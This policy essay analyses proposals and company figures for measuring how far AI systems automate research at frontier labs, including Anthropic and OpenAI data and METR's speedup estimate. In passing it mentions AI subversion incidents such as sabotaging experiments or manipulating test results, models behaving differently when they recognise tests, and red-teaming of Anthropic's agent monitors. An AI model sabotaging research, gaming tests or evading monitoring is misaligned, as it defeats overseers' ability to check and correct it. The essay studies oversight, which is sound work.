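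The scheme was voluntary, and Stix and colleagues suggested that governments could offer companies better data centre security, access to energy or faster permits in return. The state laws rely on penalties instead. The proposal's main strength is its timing, because officials would get the system card when internal use began, not weeks later. But the documents would not show how much research the model then did.

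### Fourteen measurements of automated research

Chan and colleagues want to track the extent of automation, the pace of AI progress, and what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much checking AI-run research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen this gap. If AI systems double the amount of code a company produces, there is more to review, and if the company also cuts its research staff, there are fewer people to review it. Automation can also narrow the gap, because AI systems leave detailed logs and can help with the checking.

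The paper recommends that governments develop confidential reporting for four of the measurements. The other ten are mainly for companies and outside researchers.

| Measurement | How to collect it | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Test models on coding, replicating papers and choosing ideas | Whether AI could do more of the research | Real projects are vaguer and longer, and test answers can leak into training data |
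| Comparison trials | Give the same tasks to people, AI systems and mixed teams | Whether people still add anything | Participants' skills differ, so results from different years are hard to compare |
| Sabotage drills | Instruct an AI system to sabotage work in a copy of the company's research environment | How often the company's monitoring catches it | They don't show whether a model would try this unprompted |
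| Misalignment tests | Test models for cheating, sabotage and deception | How much oversight models need | Models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them |
| Compute efficiency | Compare the compute needed each year to reach a fixed score | The pace of AI progress | Gains may come from better data or larger training runs |
| Staff surveys | Ask researchers how much time AI saves them on each kind of task | Whether safety teams gain as much as other teams | People misjudge their own productivity |
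| Researchers' time | Use software to classify what researchers do on their screens | A shift from doing research to directing and checking AI | It misses thinking done away from the computer, and priorities change |
| Defects in AI-made work | Sample code and analyses, and record who reviewed them and what went wrong | Whether checking is keeping up | Companies define defects and reviews differently |
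| Number of researchers | Use staff records, by team | Whether AI is replacing people | Staff numbers can rise until AI can do the last human tasks |
| Permission lists | Record what AI systems may do, and with whose approval | How much companies trust AI to act alone | Approval may be a formality |

One of the four measurements for governments is a survey of AI use in high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run, dividing compute between teams or releasing a model. When staff approve a decision, they would record whether AI had suggested options, analysed data, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change, and how closely anyone had checked its work. The answers would be subjective, and researchers might play down AI's role to protect their reputations.

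Companies would also report subversion incidents, in which an AI system actually tried to undermine research, for example by sabotaging an experiment or manipulating test results. They would record how they discovered each incident, how serious it was, and whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. The case in which OpenAI's model published its NanoGPT result would probably be worth recording, with the conflicting instructions noted as a possible cause, although it hardly fits California's definition of an incident. The number of incidents is hard to interpret because it rises both when models behave worse and when monitoring improves, and it omits undetected ones.

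A third report would break down the company's compute by use, including pre-training, experiments, internal inference and inference for customers. Suppose internal inference grows from 10 units to 30. If inference for customers grows from 90 units to 270, the internal share of inference stays at 10%, and the company may just be growing. If inference for customers stays at 90, the internal share rises to 25%, which suggests that AI is doing more of the research. Companies already track compute closely to control costs, but they would need to agree on the categories.

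The last of the four is the capital share, or compute costs as a percentage of all spending on AI research and development. It should rise as AI takes over work from people, and companies can calculate it from their accounts. But other changes can have the same effect. A company that spends $4 billion on compute and $1 billion on staff and everything else has a capital share of 80%. If it cuts that $1 billion by a third because AI does the work, the share rises to about 86%. The same happens if the company makes no cuts and chip prices go up by half. An official would need the compute breakdown or staff numbers to tell these cases apart.

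Chan and colleagues suggest that governments might collect these data as industry-wide totals to protect individual companies. With so few frontier developers, a total could hide the most important case, a sharp increase at one company. If one of five companies raised its internal share of inference from 20% to 60% and the others stayed at 20%, the average would rise only to 28%. The government's four also omit permission lists, which is surprising because the paper considers them fairly easy to compile and an official managing immediate risks would want to know which systems can change code or start training runs without approval.

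Most of the 14 measurements record automation that has already happened, and some could change very little just as research accelerates. Suppose AI does 90% of a project instantly and people do the remaining 10% at their usual pace, so the project takes a tenth of the time. If the AI share rises to 95%, the project takes a twentieth of the time. Ignoring other limits such as compute, the speed has doubled while the measurement has risen only five points. Automation can also be high with little acceleration if every project still has to wait for a few people to set its direction.

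### Fifteen questions about internal models

Charnock and colleagues focus more on whether internal use is safe. They drew their questions from research on internal risks and from what developers already publish about released models, and grouped the questions under four headings.

| Category | Examples of what a developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on public tests of AI research skill; how internal models differ from public ones, for example in hacking; the share of internal inference that goes to internally deployed models |
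| Usage | What tasks the models do; whether they usually run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days; the share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews, and how |
| Safety mitigations | What monitoring and human approval the company uses; how it has tried to defeat its own safeguards; results of misalignment tests |
| Governance | Which uses the company prohibits, such as models changing their own weights; who has access; which behaviours it watches for and how it would respond |

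The paper defines an internally deployed model by the privileged tasks it does, whereas Stix and colleagues count only systems available exclusively to the developer. Under Stix and colleagues' definition, Claude Mythos Preview would have stopped being internally deployed once Anthropic gave selected partners access, even if Anthropic's staff kept using it as before. A company could avoid a reporting duty based on that definition by selling access to a single customer.

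Charnock and colleagues accept that "unreleased models", which nobody outside the developer has used, pose distinct risks, since outsiders would struggle to judge how dangerous a stolen one was. They expect developers to use nearly all of these models for privileged tasks anyway. A law based on their definition could still miss an unreleased model that staff used only for tasks such as drafting contracts.

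Their definition also makes the question about inference ambiguous. At one point the paper describes the figure as a comparison between internally deployed and public models, but a model can be both. A developer that used one model for all its internal work, including research, and sold the same model to the public could report 100% on one reading and 0% on the other. The figure would stay the same if all internal use grew tenfold, so the compute breakdown that Chan and colleagues propose would be more useful for detecting faster research.

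The question about human review better shows whether people are keeping up. Reviewers who can check 5,000 changes to the training pipeline a month would cover half of them if the company made 10,000, but only a sixth if AI systems increased the number to 30,000. The company could keep the share at half by having reviewers skim, so the paper's list also includes the method of review.

Developers would update their answers every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. Charnock and colleagues prefer this to adding a section to each new model's system card, because a system card could leave out research unrelated to that model. They leave "significant" for others to define, but favour requiring a new report whenever something invalidates the developer's last safety case or the developer gives a model a new kind of privileged task.

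If a developer cannot answer every question, the paper prioritizes four: what behaviours it monitors and how it would respond, how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones, what safeguards it has, and how much of its training pipeline humans review. Only the last requires a number. The answers would help an official manage risk but reveal little about research speedup. The paper also discusses asking how many internal deployments are active at once, but does not include that question.

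### The costs of disclosure

The most obvious risk of reporting is exposing trade secrets. A breakdown of compute could reveal a company's research strategy or an upcoming training run, and a description of how it uses AI could show rivals what to copy. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish only broad summaries, give details to regulators or outside evaluators in confidence, and release some facts after a delay. That should avoid most of the commercial risk if the recipients can keep the information safe.

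Publishing figures could also push rivals to move faster. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes a game-theory paper in which more transparency between rivals can make things worse before it makes them better. The firms in the model are racing towards disaster, and each can stop. When firms trust each other only moderately, faster detection of whether a rival has stopped means they lose less by racing on until they have proof, so firms that would have stopped early no longer do. Only very fast detection makes stopping stable again. The result is theoretical, and it is hard to say how fast detection through published quarterly reports would be. A confidential report to a government would avoid this problem because rivals would not see it.

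Charnock and colleagues admit that confidentiality protects a company's public reputation but cannot stop a regulator from finding its practices inadequate. They think companies benefit from discovering weaknesses early, but companies may also stop looking for problems they would have to report. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose safety tests could discourage rigorous testing. The lead author worked on this earlier proposal at Google DeepMind. They suggest legal protection for companies that report in good faith, and removing names from reports that go to other companies. Legal protection would reduce the penalty for finding a problem, but a company could still avoid embarrassment by not testing. A law that specified which measurements to take would leave less room for this than one that, like Biden's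 order, only required companies to share the results of tests they had chosen to run.

Some items would take much more work to report than others. Chan and colleagues rate staff surveys and the capital share as easy to collect, whereas monitoring for subversion could take a lot of engineering and compute. Charnock and colleagues expect the largest burden to come at the start, when a developer inventories its internal models, but they don't estimate its size. Regular testing would also be expensive, so they would limit it to major updates or every 90 days. Small companies with large models might struggle, but firms that publish long system cards already have much of the material.

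A company that knows officials are watching a number also has a reason to distort it. It could train models on the tests, understate its automation for fear of government intervention, or split simple changes into many parts to raise the share of changes that are reviewed. Chan and colleagues recommend using several measurements together, agreeing on how to take them, and having outside bodies collect some of the data. Figures that companies also need for their own accounts and planning, such as research spending and compute use, are probably the hardest to distort, which is a good reason to keep the compute breakdown and capital share on the government's list, even though neither measures research speedup directly.

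### Who should receive the information

Each downside depends on who reads the report. Public reports allow the widest scrutiny. Kwon and Casper observe that companies often improve their products when problems become visible, a pressure that is missing from internal use. But public reports are also the most likely to reach rivals and thieves, so Stix and colleagues would tell the public only about a company's safety rules and oversight arrangements, not about what its models can do.

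Governments can receive much more information, and they can act on it. Kolt and colleagues say a government recipient should be able to protect the information, understand it, respond to it and act impartially. They would also let different agencies receive different information, so that a biosecurity agency, for example, would get test results on biological weapons. Few agencies would meet all four conditions today. CAISI depends mostly on voluntary agreements, and the reported White House request to its officials raises doubts about its impartiality. California's emergency office has a legal right to summaries but no express power to ask for the tests behind them.

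Trusted third parties, such as METR, may understand the material better than officials. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Such evaluators can sign confidentiality agreements and see more than a written report contains. But they usually need the developer's consent for access and cannot order changes, so they work better alongside a regulator than in place of one.

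Rival developers are the most contentious recipients. Kolt and colleagues propose giving details of training and use only to governments, while sharing information about risks, incidents and safeguards with governments, participating developers and independent experts. To prevent free-riding, only developers that contributed information would receive any. This division would work well for a warning that models had found a way around a common type of monitoring, since other companies could check their own systems without learning how the first company trains its models. But the categories overlap, because a technique for making a model follow instructions is both a safeguard and a valuable capability.

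A different idea, internal model transparency, would require a company that starts using a model internally to offer the model itself to researchers at rival companies. An internal model that speeds up research would then give its developer less of an advantage, so companies would have less reason to race to build one. Safety teams at other companies could also look for dangerous behaviour that the developer had missed.

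In the short term, the rule could speed up overall AI progress by helping weaker companies catch up, and it would give more people access to models that might be unsafe to release. Companies might get around it by offering rivals a weakened version, charging a prohibitive price, or keeping a new model within a small group and describing the work as testing. Even if the rule worked, governments would learn which models companies used, but not how much research the models did or how much they sped it up.

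Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* discusses a plan for still broader openness by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Developers would publish every new algorithmic discovery immediately, so that outsiders could recognise dangerous research and press for it to stop. The plan depends on the United States and China agreeing to regulate frontier AI jointly. Without an agreement, publishing everything would give each country's discoveries to competitors who might not publish theirs.

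## Anthropic's and OpenAI's own figures on AI-run research

No American or European law requires developers to measure how much of their research is done by AI, but Anthropic and OpenAI each published figures on this in September 2026. Both companies used internal records, but they measured different things in different ways. In November, after eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's data, the outside evaluator METR estimated how much faster the company's models were improving.

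### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee the AI agents doing it, and how the company divides its compute. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. Anthropic built a prototype measure of AI's part in the research, called the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company reviewed internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on a scale from AL0 to AL5 developed by Epoch AI.

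| Level | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| AL0 | People do all of it |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large portions of a task under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises |
| AL5 | AI finds the problem, decides what to do, builds and tests a solution and puts it into use without a person |

Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work, including that 26%, was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5, so "led" means less than it sounds. For example, if a researcher asks Claude to find out why a training run is slow and later checks the finished repair, the task is at AL4, but the researcher still chose the problem.

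Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk in having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work, and the lack of any standard method. A model reading Slack messages might credit Claude for work that a person had specified in an unrecorded conversation. The index also depends on how the rater divides up the work. If AI leads two of ten equal tasks, its share is 20%, but if the rater splits each of those two into three smaller tasks, its share rises to 43% (six of fourteen). A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to come from these effects alone, so I trust the direction of the change more than the exact figure.

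About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked all their actions before they took effect. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 in total. A slower system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people looked at about 50 of them. In one week of July, safety work took about 6% of the compute for AI research and about 12% of the compute for AI-driven research. Anthropic calls these shares conservative and warns that some safety research needs a lot of people and little compute.

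### Code and staff estimates

Anthropic's best-known figure is Claude's share of the code merged into the company's codebase, which *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put at over 80% in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The headline of The Decoder's report gave a less exact 90%. The report also covers an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output and notes that the real gain in productivity is unclear.

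Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argues that eight times as much code does not necessarily mean a large research speedup. If writing code took half of researchers' time, and every result needed fixed amounts of code and other work, then making coding instant would at most double their results, which would require only twice the code. An eightfold rise would then mean that most of the extra code went to ideas that nobody would previously have thought worth trying. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports another limit, human code review, which became the new constraint as Claude wrote more.

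Staff estimates are also rising quickly. According to gentic.news, a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff found a median gain in output of about four times with Claude Mythos Preview, in line with the figure in the model's system card. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, staff using the most capable internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

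There is good experimental evidence that people misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI.

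The tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's. METR has since repeated the experiment and announced newer data in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Developers from the original trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, although neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no effect. METR also doubted these numbers because many developers kept tasks out of the experiment that they no longer wanted to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the true gain may be larger.

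The developers studied in 2025 believed AI had cut the time their tasks took to 80% of normal, but it had raised that time to 119%, so their estimate was off by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff erred by the same factor, a reported fourfold gain would be 2.7-fold and a reported twelvefold gain would be eightfold. The error may differ for other people and better tools. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, citing its sample size, the framing and coarseness of its questions, and the 2025 research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR in November called the twelvefold answers very weak evidence because staff gave them quickly in informal Slack polls and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's.

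### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, announced that the company had reached its September goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI set both goals and judged for itself that it had met the first.

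Most of OpenAI's evidence is about how much its researchers use agents. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. The research organisation's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday its staff worked. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's.

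In a 40-hour week, the 3.1 figure comes to 124 hours of agent time per researcher, less than one agent would log by running day and night all week. The figure counts time regardless of what the agents achieve, so an agent that is slow or that fails and starts again raises the total. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI's "researchers" include managers and people who build infrastructure, and its data cover most but not all use of agents.

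OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's categories of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every category grew between January and August. Research and infrastructure code was the largest in January, and technical help and monitoring of training runs have since grown noticeably. High-level planning remained a very small part of the output. Researchers asked one another for technical help less often, and one team stopped holding its regular sessions for troubleshooting experiments.

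The most informative figure is OpenAI's success rate for agents on tasks researchers gave them. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had completed each task and how long it would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may well include many of the more open-ended ones.

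Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI says its available compute had grown significantly over the same period, so agents cannot account for all of the rise. It also reports that after it tightened security around its Astra model on 7 August, the chips allocated to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59.2% in a week. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. An official tracking only the most advanced model would have seen a sharp drop in research, although most of the compute had moved to other models.

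### Why the share and the speedup come apart

Like the bakery whose machine did all the mixing, a company can hand AI a high share of its research and go only a little faster. Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and AI does a fraction *f* of it *s* times faster than people did. The rest takes as long as before, so the project now takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*. The speedup is

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

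Under Amdahl's law, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole project can go. If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, the project takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, so it goes about 3.6 times faster. If AI does 26% of the work, the other 74% still takes as long as before, so the project can go at most about 1.35 times faster, even if AI's share takes no time.

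Anthropic's research may be more than 35% faster, because the formula assumes that the remaining 74% of the work goes at its old speed, and most of that work is at AL3, where people and AI collaborate. If AI did 26% of the work instantly, made another 64% go twice as fast, and left the last 10% unchanged, the work would take 0.32 + 0.10 = 0.42 of the old time, a speedup of about 2.4. If collaboration made the 64% go only 1.5 times faster, the speedup would be about 1.9. The overall speedup therefore depends more on how much faster the collaborative work goes, which the index does not measure, than on the 26% in the headlines.

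The formula also assumes that *f* is a share of the work people used to do, measured by the time it took them, but AI often does work that nobody did before. If a team has 100 hours of work a week, and AI adds tests and charts that would have taken people another 25 hours, AI now does 20% of the team's work, but the original work still takes 100 hours. The extra tests and charts may be useful, but they don't count as time saved.

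### Compute as a second limit

Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments, which need compute. In a simple model of this limit, research output is proportional to labour^0.4 × compute^0.6. If compute stays fixed, ten times the labour gives 10^0.4, or about 2.5 times the output. In the earlier example, where AI did 80% of the work ten times faster, the 3.6-fold gain in labour would raise output only about 1.7-fold.

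The power of 0.4 is an assumption. Under Anthropic's estimates for Mythos Preview, productivity would have to rise fortyfold to double the rate of progress, which implies a power of about 0.19. The table applies both powers to the productivity gains that staff reported and to a fortyfold gain.

| Gain in staff productivity | Research speedup if the power is 0.19 | Research speedup if the power is 0.4 |
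|---|---|---|
| 4 times (reported for Mythos Preview) | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 12 times (reported in October 2026) | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 40 times | 2.0 | 4.4 |

The table takes the staff's answers at face value, though the trials give good reason to doubt them. It also treats compute as fixed, although developers buy more every year, and ignores ways that AI could get more out of each experiment, such as catching a bug before a long run starts. The table could overstate the gains if people and compute cannot easily substitute for each other, because the gains would then flatten out sooner than any fixed exponent suggests. Choosing between exponents of 0.19 and 0.4 changes the answer more than choosing between a fourfold and a twelvefold gain in productivity, so a government with perfect data on automation would still have to determine how much compute limits research.

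### From "not yet by a factor of 2" to about 2

Anthropic has also estimated how much AI speeds up its research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic was less sure in a private version of the report. Its central estimate there was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR saw the private version and calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators.

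Even a difference that small may matter, because Anthropic's safety rules include an early-warning threshold for automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Later figures were in the same range. September's Claude Opus 5.5 system card estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, estimated 1.7 times. On 5 November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* put the speedup at about two times.

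METR's central calculation used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing also on interviews and internal data, METR judged overall that the rate of improvement on well-specified tasks had doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

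*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR also warned that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. But the estimate could be too low if AI takes over more kinds of research work.

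METR's doubling also compares Anthropic's progress with its own past rather than with progress without AI, so it is not quite a measure of research speedup. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the change, AI has sped up progress by a factor of roughly 1.7 or 1.8 since the earlier period. Staff were already using AI then, so the speedup compared with no AI would be somewhat larger. METR thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025, which fits Anthropic's explanation in April that its human researchers were behind the rise it had measured by then.

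Part of the rise is visible only in Anthropic's internal models. According to The Indian Express, METR had data on three unreleased models, whose training Anthropic finished between July and October. Adding new internal models raised the estimate from the Haiku card's 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz observes that, going by the public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise not changed. This is a direct case for reporting internal capability, since a regulator who relied on released models could reasonably have drawn the wrong conclusion.

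Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic, which had the right to redact the assessment, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised the company's own analysis within weeks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

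### Is the loop feeding itself?

Recursive self-improvement would require progress to keep accelerating, so a twofold speedup alone is not enough. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's automation data that Claude would be leading internal research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year.

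Todd's projection is about the share of research done by AI, not the speed of research, and the part that remains may be the hardest. OpenAI's agents were doing very little high-level planning in August, and METR learned at Anthropic that AI was mainly assisting researchers, with only some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. There is some evidence that models' judgment is improving. In Anthropic's tests, according to gentic.news, the best model chose a better next step than the human researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But the models were choosing the next step in a session that a person had already set up, which is far from choosing what to research.

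The simple compute model also suggests that the feedback loop is damped. Anthropic's staff reported a productivity gain of about four times in March and about twelve times in October. With an exponent of 0.4, that tripling multiplies research speed by 1.55, and with an exponent of 0.19, by about 1.2. For the loop to run away, each round of faster progress would have to bring a much bigger productivity gain than the one before, or AI would have to ease the compute shortage.

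However, METR found no evidence of significant limits on algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the underlying analysis. Forecasters had also underestimated the speedup. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI risk, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. I think the evidence supports a real and growing speedup at one company, but it does not yet show whether the growth will continue once human judgment and compute become the main limits.

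### Which figures a government could use

OpenAI says it and its competitors should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic has suggested that other developers publish measurements like its own. The two companies' figures cannot yet be compared. Both drew on Epoch AI's work, but OpenAI used its list of research activities and Anthropic used its scale of automation. Google's report that AI generates half of its new code adds little, for the same reasons that Anthropic's 80% figure does. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic.

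| Published figure | Use as it stands |
|---|---|
| Number of agents running, and how many of their actions the monitor checks and blocks (Anthropic) | Good for managing immediate risk, though it covers one platform and omits what the agents can access |
| Agent time per human workday, and inference per researcher (OpenAI) | Good for following one company over time, if it keeps its method the same |
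| Safety's share of research compute (Anthropic) | Sound in principle, but one week in July is too short a sample |
| Share of long tasks that needed human help (OpenAI) | Useful for judging how independently agents work, once outsiders have checked the AI classifier |
| R&D Automation Index (Anthropic) | Direction of change only |
| Share of merged code (Anthropic) | Says almost nothing about speedup |
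| Staff estimates of productivity (Anthropic) | Not usable without an experiment to correct them |
| Acceleration of about two, possibly 1.3 to 3 (METR) | The best estimate available, but too wide to trigger a legal duty |

The most reliable figures come from logs and accounts, which companies keep anyway, but these figures are also the furthest from what a government tracking recursive self-improvement most wants to know. A law imposing a duty once research speedup reached two would have been hard to apply to Anthropic in 2026. In August, the company could truthfully say that it did not believe it had reached two, while METR got 1.97 from the same private report. Three months later, plausible values still ranged from well below two to well above it.

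## Policy institutes' plans for regular federal filings

Anthropic and OpenAI each chose which figures on automated research to publish in September 2026, so outsiders cannot compare the two sets. A month earlier, two policy groups had proposed ways to get such figures regularly. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposed a federal law requiring frontier developers to report to the government every quarter, mostly in confidence. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the Institute for Progress, a science and technology policy think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) preferred that companies publish most of the same information voluntarily.

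### Two forms borrowed from the stock market

ARI adapted its filings from two forms that publicly traded companies send to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets. Form 10-Q is a quarterly report on a company's accounts and the main changes in its business. Larger companies must file it within 40 days of the end of the quarter. Form 8-K covers important events between those reports, such as a merger, a bankruptcy or a change of auditor, and companies usually have four business days to file it. In 2023, the SEC added serious cyberattacks to the list.

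The 10-Q suits tracking research speedup because readers can compare one quarter with the next. The 8-K keeps companies from withholding news until the next report is due, so it is useful for managing immediate risks.

ARI's version would be part of a larger law. The government would also set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks, and its own examiners would test models and inspect safety practices. In an emergency, senior officials could halt a model's internal use for 72 hours, and for longer if they asked a court for an extension within that time.

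### Which developers would file

A developer would have to file if it had trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and had spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. ARI has dropped the revenue test it suggested in its May letter to President Trump, so a developer with no customers would still have to file. California's law would exempt the same developer from its duties on internal use.

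Both conditions still concern training. At the 2024 rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed, a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP cost about $84 million. A company that did one such run and then spent a billion dollars running the model for its own research would meet the first condition but not the second. ARI wants the regulator to review the compute figure on a fixed schedule and eventually, with help from CAISI, to define frontier models by their capabilities, but neither step would change the spending condition.

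### What a filing would contain

The blueprint requires safety frameworks to address automated AI research, weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control, but it requires separate filings only for automated research. ARI gives three reasons. Faster research could speed up every other danger and might outpace officials' updates to their standards. Human oversight shrinks as automation grows, which makes reporting harder to set up later. And companies are accumulating evidence that could settle whether automated research leads to runaway acceleration or a stall, but they have an incentive to keep it private.

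Under ARI's plan, Congress would set four broad categories of disclosure in law and leave subcategories, measurement rules and deadlines to the regulator. ARI names only one of the four, "safety, evaluation, and oversight". In each category, a developer would report figures that an outsider could audit, such as the share of its compute devoted to autonomous work.

Developers could add their own estimates, but only as a supplement. ARI's example is researcher-equivalent hours, the time human researchers would have needed for the work AI did. If an agent finishes in one hour what would take a person eight, that counts as eight hours. The eight-hour figure is itself a guess, and such guesses are especially unreliable for work that no person would have bothered to do. Developers in METR's 2025 trial judged their own time savings badly, so ARI is right to make compute the main measure.

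Each filing would also describe the state of human review, using a test with four conditions:

- People can step in before an AI system's outputs or actions feed into other research, and they do.
- The outputs arrive slowly enough, and in small enough numbers, for a supervisor to assess each distinct action properly.
- The supervisor has enough information and resources to verify that the system is safe.
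- The company's review procedures keep people in material control of decisions that AI makes on its own.

A developer would back this up with numbers, such as the share of autonomous outputs that a person examined.

If the second condition is read literally, every large developer would fail it in every filing, and officials would learn nothing from the result. Anthropic's monitor made about a billion decisions in August 2026. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 2.8 million hours, which is a month's work for more than 17,000 people. The regulator would need to use a larger unit, such as a finished experiment or a change to the training code.

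The share of outputs examined also means little unless the company explains how it picked them. For the transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring flags, the share would be about 0.05%, or 50 of 100,000 a week, but reading the 50 most suspicious might catch more than reading 5,000 at random.

### Who decides what "autonomous" means

ARI does not define autonomous work, though its main measure depends on the term. Based on its ratings for August 2026, Anthropic could have reported 0% of its work as autonomous if the term meant work that AI did alone, 26% if it meant work that AI led, or over 90% if it meant work that AI did large portions of. Shares of compute would differ from these shares of work, but they would also depend on the definition.

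The autonomous share of compute is also hard to define because it depends on whether experiments count. Suppose an agent uses one unit of compute to design an experiment that takes 99 units to run. The autonomous share is 1% if only the agent's own inference counts and 100% if the experiment counts too. The Institute for Progress report lists a measure that would help, the ratio of compute used for AI-designed experiments to compute used for human-designed ones. Companies would then have to record who designed each experiment, which is awkward when a researcher and an agent designed it together.

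Leaving the definition to a regulator is sensible, because any wording Congress chose in 2026 would probably be out of date within a year or two. But developers would then lobby over the definition, and each change to it would break the series of figures that makes quarterly filing worthwhile. The regulator could avoid these breaks by asking for figures under both the old and the new definition for a few quarters.

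### What counts as a material change

Between quarterly reports, ARI's plan would give a developer four business days to report a material shift in the automation of its research. In securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Courts and companies have argued over that test for decades, but it does specify whose judgment applies. ARI does not define an equivalent of the reasonable investor for government readers.

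Reporting rules based on investors' concerns would be a poor way for the government to learn about AI research speedup. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes covering AI in existing SEC reports. Its examples of incidents that companies should treat as material include systematic model failures, major service outages and losing access to another company's model. These events cost a company money or customers. A sudden jump in research speed would do neither, and a company might consider it very good news.

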